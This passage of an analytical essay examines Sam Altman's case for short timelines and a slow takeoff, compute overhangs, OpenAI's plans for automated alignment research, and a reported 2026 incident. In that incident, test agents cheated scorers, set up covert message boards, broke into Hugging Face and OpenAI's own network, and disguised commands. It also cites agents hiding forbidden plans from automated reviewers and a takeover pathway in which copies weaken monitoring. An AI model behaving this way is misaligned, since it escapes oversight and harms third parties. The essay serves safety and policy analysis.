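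The argument also assumes that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it. During takeoff, researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and legislators, who mostly react to things that already exist, can respond to those systems. Finally, the argument assumes that developers can get through a slow takeoff safely, since arranging one would otherwise be pointless.

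Even in this reconstruction, long timelines with a slow takeoff would be better still, because people would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. So the best version of the argument shows, at most, that people who aim for long timelines and a slow takeoff are likely to get long timelines and a fast takeoff, not that short timelines with a slow takeoff are safest, as Altman claimed. His claim could still be true if coordination were so much easier in the 2020s that it outweighed decades of extra preparation, but he gave no evidence for that.

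### A two-year freeze

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year. If governments freeze training for two years while chips keep improving and companies keep buying them, the first model trained afterward can use 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing power as the last one before the freeze.

The table gives the size of the largest training run in this case and in three others, with the first run counted as 1.

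| | Start | After 1 year | Just before 2 years | Just after 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Freeze, and available computing power still grows fourfold a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| Freeze, and growth falls to twofold a year until it ends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Freeze, then a limit of fourfold growth a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Altman's worry is best supported if AGI takes a run of size 64. AGI then arrives after three years in both of the first two rows, so the freeze doesn't delay it. The freeze only removes the systems in between, from which people might have learned something.

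But a freeze would probably also reduce investment in chips. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that AI is one of the main markets for these chips, so banning AI progress should slow hardware progress too. If growth falls to twofold a year, the jump is only fourfold, the same as a normal year's growth, and AGI comes a year later than it would have without the freeze. If growth stops altogether, there is no jump.

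Governments could also lift the freeze gradually, as in the last row. AGI would then arrive two years late and the steps would stay the same size, but a developer that broke the limit could still use the spare chips to make the 16-fold jump. This approach is close to the limit on the growth of computing power that Altman suggested in the same essay.

The length of the pause matters a great deal. At fourfold growth a year, a two-week pause allows a jump of about 5 percent, so the argument has little force against pauses that short. Even after a two-year pause, the jump would take months, because engineers would have to learn to train a model on 16 times as many chips.

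An overhang can build up without a freeze. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* describes how computing power could keep getting cheaper while AI research plateaus, making progress explosive once somebody finds a new approach. This extends Altman's worry to any long timeline that ends with such a breakthrough. But if AGI takes until 2050 because steady research takes that long, developers use each year's chips as they arrive, and little unused computing power accumulates. Altman expected steady progress, so he had less reason than most people to fear a plateau.

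Some readers thought short timelines would make takeoff faster. In the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, one of them argued that developers could still greatly increase their use of computing power over the next few years, so AGI that came very soon would arrive with a large overhang. Another replied that Altman probably meant that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both can be right, because the first argument is about how much more companies could quickly spend on computing power and the second is about how much each dollar buys. Which effect is larger depends on how close companies are to their spending limit when AGI arrives, which a developer can't know in advance.

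### Can a developer choose a slow takeoff?

OpenAI can make AGI come sooner by spending more and hiring more researchers. It has much less control over takeoff speed, which depends mostly on how the technology works. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Nate Soares told Altman, while the essay was still a draft, that he expected sharp changes in AI whether or not OpenAI released its systems continuously. If he is right, hurrying shortens the time to prepare without slowing the takeoff.

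Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent with a slow takeoff and 30 percent with a fast one if AGI comes late, and 10 percent and 40 percent if it comes soon. If waiting gives a 50 percent chance of a slow takeoff, the overall risk is 17.5 percent. Hurrying reduces that risk only if it raises the chance of a slow takeoff to more than 75 percent. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but a small increase in the chance of a slow takeoff is unlikely to be enough when hurrying makes both kinds of takeoff more dangerous.

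It is just as uncertain whether a slower takeoff would make up for the years lost before it. Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though it suspected the forecasters were overreacting. If hurrying removed all twelve of those years and made takeoff two years longer, each added year of takeoff would have to be worth six of the lost years to make up for them.

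Accepting shorter timelines for a slower takeoff might make sense for researchers with nothing to study beforehand, but researchers told Astral Codex Ten that existing systems already kept them fully occupied. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was hardly anything to experiment on. Soares thought that if AI capabilities stopped improving immediately, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on. A slightly longer takeoff would help parliaments even less. The EU's AI Act took more than five years from proposal to enforcement, so two extra years would help only governments that had started legislating well before takeoff.

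### Software on the same chips

Altman treats chips as the main limit on takeoff. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a takeoff in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through software improvements, such as better training methods, without new hardware. In that case, a shortage of chips might not give society much time.

In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, the largest overhang is in software efficiency, and takeoff uses it up faster than any other. If investment has not reached its maximum before takeoff begins, as with short timelines, increasing investment makes takeoff significantly faster. Altman expected short timelines to make takeoff slower. The model is only illustrative, so it can't show that he was wrong, but it shows that short timelines don't lead to a slow takeoff unless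 chips matter more than software.

A defender could answer that hurrying uses up the software overhang too, because researchers who work hard now will find the easy improvements before AI can find them all at once. This answer works if the supply of improvements is fairly small. If every improvement makes others possible, years of hard work may leave as many for AI to find as there were at the start.

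### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for past cases in which outside events held a technology back while its main ingredient kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. It found no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and serious progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the Second World War, and once someone put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to its old trend. Few people were trying to break the record because it had little economic or military value. If it had mattered more, someone might have used a jet engine sooner and made progress smoother.

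On a graph, optical cables look more like an overhang, with a pause followed by rapid growth back to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause. The next generation of cable needed three changes at once, while most earlier ones had needed only one. This makes optical cables better evidence for a jump after a research plateau than for a jump after a ban.

AI Impacts suggested that bans rarely produce overhangs because governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted all experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources), and strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar the following year. Investors and talented people may also leave a field during a ban and be slow to come back.

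The study is good evidence that overhangs are uncommon, but weaker evidence about what would follow a temporary freeze on AI. Most of the technologies never had a pause that came from outside and ended completely, so their graphs couldn't have shown a jump after one. AI Impacts still considered an overhang plausible, though not the most likely result of a pause.

### OpenAI's own demand for chips

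A company worried about unused computing power has a reason not to create more of it. In February 2024, a year after the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's chip ambitions* gives the venture's code name as Tigris. Obsolete predicted that Altman wouldn't raise that much, but calculated that even 1 percent would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

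OpenAI kept expanding through Stargate, the data-centre project it announced with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* mentions further announcements that year involving Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle. By November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion on computing power, about a hundred times its expected revenue for the year, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman's $1.4T spending "sell your shares" answer triggers widespread skepticism* (2025). When an investor asked how OpenAI would pay for this, Altman talked about unreleased hardware and automating science, but that answer doesn't address takeoff speed.

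A larger supply of chips makes a fast takeoff easier, even if the chips are already in use. Altman could say that chips in use are not an overhang, because if OpenAI puts each new data centre to work as soon as it opens, capability rises in steps and no unused computing power builds up. That is a fair answer about idle chips, but much of this computing power serves customers, and a company can reassign it. Suppose OpenAI uses 900,000 chips to run ChatGPT and 100,000 for research when it builds its first AGI. By cutting back ChatGPT, it could give its research up to ten times as many chips without buying any. It could then run more copies of the AGI to work on its successor.

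Obsolete wrote that it would be great to hear from Altman if he had changed his mind about overhangs. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have replied publicly. One reader in the LessWrong thread suspected that the argument had only rationalised what Altman wanted to do anyway. Another pointed out that, according to OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4, the company had delayed that model's release to reduce acceleration, which seems inconsistent with the idea that faster is safer.

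OpenAI's interest in computing power also predates the argument. In *An Alien Mind*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, Pachocki wrote that the company had realised around 2017 how much progress depended on computing power, and had then sought far more of it than it first planned. He said this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. That explains the spending better than a wish to avoid an overhang does, though the argument may still be correct even if it is convenient for OpenAI.

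In the same essay, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". If OpenAI held back scaling for a long time while its data centres kept growing, it would create the kind of overhang that Altman warned about in 2023. It could avoid this by slowing its chip purchases along with its training, or by agreeing in advance how fast training may grow once it resumes.

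## Using AI to do alignment research

Gradual release is supposed to give safety researchers knowledge and time, but they still have to find a way to control a superintelligence. OpenAI's main alignment method in 2023 relied on people judging a model's answers, which stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI planned to solve this by having AI do much of the research, with each generation of models helping make the next one safe.

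Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2024, said in 2023 that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that aligning the next model was a much easier problem. It is easier only if the next model is close in ability to the current one, because an AI assistant can't reliably check a successor it doesn't understand. Using AI to do alignment research therefore requires the small steps that Altman's argument already assumes. But OpenAI can build its models in small steps without releasing them, since its own staff can use the assistant.

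Smaller steps help much only if the risk per step shrinks faster than the step size, because smaller steps also mean more steps. Suppose OpenAI reaches superintelligence in five large steps, each with a 10 percent risk that the new model is misaligned and nobody notices. The chance that all five go well is 59 percent. With 20 steps, each a quarter of the size and with a quarter of the risk, the chance is 60 percent. If each of the 20 steps had a 1 percent risk instead, the chance would be 82 percent.

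### The plan of 2022

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), six months before Altman's essay. OpenAI would train models using human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. Leike and his co-authors thought a permanent solution to alignment would be very difficult to find, so they wanted instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people can.

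OpenAI already had some evidence that AI could help with evaluation. When a model wrote critical comments on summaries, people found 50 percent more flaws on average. The comments also helped people find flaws in summaries that humans had written to be wrong but look plausible.

OpenAI acknowledged several doubts about the plan. An AI assistant might have subtle biases that would grow as it helped to evaluate other systems. Most lessons from current models might be useless after a major discontinuity in AI development. Even the least capable model that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use without aligning it first.

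### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced a new team that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date. Leike and Sutskever said they would not consider the problem solved until they had convinced the wider machine learning and safety community that it was.

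In December 2023 the team published its best-known experiment, on what it called weak-to-strong generalisation. People supervising a superintelligence would be like a weak teacher with a much stronger student, so the researchers used a small model as the teacher. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on tasks with known answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained GPT-4 on those labels. They also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers to find out how well it could do, and calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

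share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (GPT-4's best score − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right, GPT-4 at its best gets 90 percent and the student gets 84 percent, the student has recovered 80 percent of the gap. The researchers recovered nearly that much on language tasks after changing the training so that GPT-4 stayed confident when it disagreed with its teacher. They recovered much less on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the one closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

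The experiment suggested that a strong model can learn the intended task from its teacher without copying all of the teacher's mistakes. But the researchers could measure how well the model did only because they had the correct answers, which nobody will have for work that people can't judge.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. In his public statement complaining about "shiny products", Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

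Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure, so it could have meant 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year for four years. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even on a generous reading, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added more. After a fourfold increase, 20 percent of the old total would be 5 percent of the new one.

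### The research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced two new goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that OpenAI might totally fail to meet them. The Superalignment team had planned to use its own automated researcher to solve the alignment problem within four years, a period that would have ended eight months before the second date.

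The goal had also broadened from the Superalignment team's automated *alignment* researcher to automating AI research in general, including research that makes models more capable. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

That phrase comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, in which the company claimed to have met the first goal. It defined an intern as AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, even when the work would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged another misalignment incident the day before.

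Over the previous six months, people had helped OpenAI's agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too. But OpenAI chose the definition and made the measurements itself, partly by having AI judge whether tasks had succeeded. The figure also covers tasks much shorter than a few days.

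The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that, between March and October, the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Some researchers also said that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely.

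### Evidence from outside OpenAI

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip. An automated evaluator scored the result on three to five tests, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. Agents were not allowed to train on test questions or copy a stronger model's answers. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

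For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents reduced the failures without eliminating them. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, they closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

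Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found a better idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The comparison is better evidence that AI can try many methods cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

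One experiment is very close to OpenAI's plan, because a weaker model worked on aligning a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten failures.

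The two models were also very close in ability. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scored 158, a gap of about seven weeks of progress at the index's recent rate of about 14 points a year. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra were 17 points apart. The experiment therefore supports the plan for very small steps, but it is little evidence that a model could align a successor a generation ahead of it.

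AI did much worse at research without a ready-made test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

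The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way. They studied only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the same Claude model that did well when it had a score to improve did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

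### Is alignment research easier to check than to do?

In 2022, OpenAI wrote that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. If so, a few people could supervise a huge amount of automated work. For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that others can check in a week, and Anthropic's agents could work for two days largely unsupervised because a test scored every attempt.

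It is less true of research in general. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. Their own study could cover only two papers because each one needed days of work from an expert on the question.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if the AI isn't sabotaging the research, the paper argues, it could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then build the next model in the false belief that it was safe. For example, if a new training method stops a model from lying in tests, the method may have made the model honest or taught it to recognise tests,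 and the scores would be the same either way.

Developers can respond by testing their methods on models with known faults. The Superalignment team planned to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its techniques detected them. This is a strong reply because researchers can check their results against a known answer. But a technique that finds planted faults may miss the ones that arise by accident.

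AI can also help check research. In the NeurIPS study, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed the serious ones with many minor ones. One AI reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds, but both papers were bad, so it's unclear whether it recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper. If the reviewer and the researcher are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots.

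Models become harder to check as they improve. According to A News, OpenAI was warning by November 2026 that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. An AI assistant could help people understand such a system, but they would then have to trust the assistant.

### Can the assistant be safe before it is powerful?

OpenAI argued in 2022 that an AI research assistant would be fairly easy to align. It would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and it could work without unrestricted internet access. OpenAI also said that language models didn't act independently or pursue their own goals.

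Chen and colleagues found some support for the point about the internet. When they removed their agents' internet access in one run, the results got no worse. But the point about independence is out of date, because OpenAI has since trained its models to work as agents for hours at a time, and some of those agents broke into Hugging Face.

Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's research agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. However, they could count only the cheating they caught, and they acknowledged that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

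OpenAI itself raised the more serious objection, that a model capable of useful alignment research may already be dangerous. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 can find ways to reduce known failures, and it is an ordinary commercial model that has caused no catastrophe. But it couldn't do open-ended research. If the hardest alignment problems require that, developers will need a more capable assistant, and they will have to rely on it before they have solved the problem they want its help with.

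A developer could reply that it doesn't have to trust the assistant, because it can limit the assistant's access, monitor everything it does and use only the results that people have verified. This is a good way to use an untrustworthy researcher if people can verify its results. The developer's argument therefore depends on the claim that alignment research is easy to check.

### Does safety keep up with capability?

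An AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable. Leike acknowledged this in March 2022, writing that most of the work in experimental alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning research, so AI might already be automating machine learning research by the time it contributed significantly to alignment.

AI may help capability research more than alignment research, because capability results are often easier to measure. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took half an hour, but some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. They worry that alignment would keep improving, but more slowly than capability.

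Suppose AI does a share *f* of some kind of research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The research as a whole then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If AI takes over 80 percent of capability research and 50 percent of safety research, capability research becomes five times as fast and safety research only twice as fast. A model that used to take a year to develop then takes 2.4 months, and in that time the safety team does what used to be 4.8 months of work. Each new model therefore gets only 40 percent as much safety research as before.

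Early signs of such a difference have appeared at OpenAI. Infobae reports that the company asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on safety monitoring said that all the ideas they named had come from people. Those working on post-training said the same, and post-training also makes models more capable, so the difference isn't simply between capability and safety. The evidence is also limited to a few people's recollections.

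A developer can make up some of the difference by moving people to safety research. According to OpenAI, the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. In the example above, an increase of that size would raise the safety research for each model from 40 to 71 percent of the old amount.

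The stronger reply is that the developer decides what its automated researchers work on. OpenAI could give most of its agents and chips to alignment and delay capability research. But its record is discouraging. It promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power and, according to Fortune, never came close to providing it.

OpenAI doesn't claim that automation alone will solve this problem. In the September post announcing its research intern, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities. That weekend its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If safety research falls behind, the plan works only if developers wait for it to catch up before building the next model.

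## Mistakes that can be corrected and mistakes that cannot

A developer that doesn't wait for safety research to catch up may learn from a failure that it went too fast. Altman accepts that some failures will happen and relies on people being able to correct them, but how much they can correct depends on the failure. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, most of its users had lost very little. If someone kills himself after a chatbot encourages him to, OpenAI can change the chatbot but can't undo his death. And if an AI system permanently takes control away from people, nobody will be able to change it.

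Trial and error is sensible for mistakes that do little harm. When a mistake permanently harms someone, the developer should also ask whether it could have learned the same thing while exposing fewer people. Developers have to avoid an irreversible failure the first time, because nobody will be able to use what it taught.

### When the fix comes too late for the victim

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They said he had killed himself after ChatGPT encouraged him, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Days later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about Adam's death and about a Connecticut man who had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. OpenAI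 announced parental controls that week. By late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which gave its engineers a specific problem to fix. So the company learned quickly from the failure, though it denied in court that it was responsible for Adam's death.

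Batt and Dinçer's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) lists seven more lawsuits that month from people who said ChatGPT had harmed them or their relatives psychologically. A year later, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

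In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them, so the figures don't measure harm it caused. OpenAI also reported that its latest model gave acceptable answers in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

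OpenAI could have exposed far fewer than 800 million users and still learned that people in acute distress were confiding in its chatbot. In a trial with 10,000 people, about 15 a week would show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI might not have learned this from a trial in 2022, though, because people only later began to ask ChatGPT for so much personal advice. It would have had to keep running trials as people's habits changed.

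### Soares's objection

Altman wanted to deploy weaker systems first so that humanity would face fewer problems that it had only one chance to solve. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, read a draft of the essay and told Altman that this wouldn't help with the one-shot problems Soares expected. He also suspected that the idea was a rationalisation for continuing the "fun/cool work" of making AI more capable.

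Soares thought that early AGIs would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If so, the most important difference between early systems and later ones is that only the later ones can take control and prevent people from correcting them. A weak system may behave well because it is aligned or because it has nothing to gain by misbehaving, and its record would look the same either way. Similarly, a bank can watch a clerk handle small sums honestly for years without learning what he would do if he could take everything and never be caught.

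Altman could reply that developers still learn a great deal from earlier failures. A training method that produces dangerous goals in a strong system may well produce similar goals in a weak one, which would pursue them clumsily. Developers might then notice the problem while the damage is small and correct it before they build a system that could do much more harm.

Suppose that without any lessons from earlier systems, there is a chance *p* that the first system able to take control would do so. Let *s* be the share of this risk that comes from faults that weaker systems also show, and suppose that each corrected failure removes a tenth of what remains of that share. After *n* corrected failures, the remaining risk is

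*p* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × 0.9ⁿ].

If *p* is 50 percent and developers correct 20 failures, the risk falls to 6 percent when weaker systems show all the faults, and to 28 percent when they show half. If they show none, it stays at 50 percent. These numbers are invented. Much of the disagreement between Altman and Soares is about *s*, the share of faults that weaker systems show. Correcting earlier failures can improve the developer's chances, but even in the best case, as Soares said, the developer still has to succeed the first time with the system that can take control.

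Soares didn't think release was the only way to improve them. He recommended more work on understanding how models function internally, which researchers can do on systems they already have.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The tests measured how well several models could attack software, and the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used one of OpenAI's internal software services as a message board and found a way to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the order of events.

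| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the internal service. Security staff rebuild it, which erases the board, and testing resumes. Agents set up a new board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster. |
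| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the break-in. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved. |

OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' part in the break-in nine days after it began, and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on behalf of METR, which didn't take payment. They worked at the company for a total of six days and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had limited the investigation mostly to that week and to the agents'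 behaviour. The investigators couldn't assess the company's safeguards or its plans for preventing another attack.

They found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to cheat on any task in the test. But the agents had read a published paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face shows that most were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI put more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, though it agreed that most already had the answer they needed. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had got the answer, so breaking into another company didn't raise their scores.

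OpenAI blamed four patterns of behaviour: cheating for higher scores, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident, 93 percent were among those 198. Developers can apply this lesson when designing tests by giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

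OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and isolated its tests more strictly. It also spent much more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning, and, according to TheWrap, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Mint quotes Altman calling the episode OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. OpenAI later paused training as well.

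### What OpenAI had and hadn't learned

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The leaders who dealt with the outage in early July didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They fixed the security faults they knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI also admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

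Noticing a failure doesn't help if the people who could act on it don't hear about it or don't see why it matters. OpenAI learned very little from the small failures of May and June and much more from the attack on another company. But a developer that responds only to large failures will do badly once a large failure can be irreversible.

OpenAI later found many other incidents that it had overlooked. Dnews reported in October that OpenAI had disclosed unauthorised intrusions or damage by agents at more than 100 organisations, and that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to find out what else had happened. Some of these incidents happened before July, and OpenAI was now looking harder, so the number doesn't show that it failed to learn from what happened in July.

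The best evidence for Altman's side is that a dangerous tendency appeared in a system too weak to take over the world. That suggests *s* is well above zero. The agents were also fairly easy to investigate. Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is much less reassured. In about 7 percent of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, agents had disguised a command they were running. The agents seemed to be doing small tests of a way to fool the scorer, but the same trick could mislead a human investigator. She thinks they could easily have hidden what they did better if they had been trying to fool people, and that future agents might. She calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one.

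Cotra judged the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They could then weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models until they controlled the company's research. This is her personal estimate, and nobody has a good way to measure the distance to a takeover. A company could also discover such agents at several stages. But her argument is a reason not to rely on agents always misbehaving in small ways first. An agent may do so once and learn from the investigation how to avoid getting caught.

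David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw its safety reports for 12 launches, resigned that autumn. Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* takes its title from his essay in The Atlantic. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argued that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error can't cause a catastrophe. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

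Airlines became safe partly by investigating crashes, but his comparison is still a good argument against relying on failures to learn, because airports are run so that a single missed message doesn't bring down a plane. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

### A failure before any release

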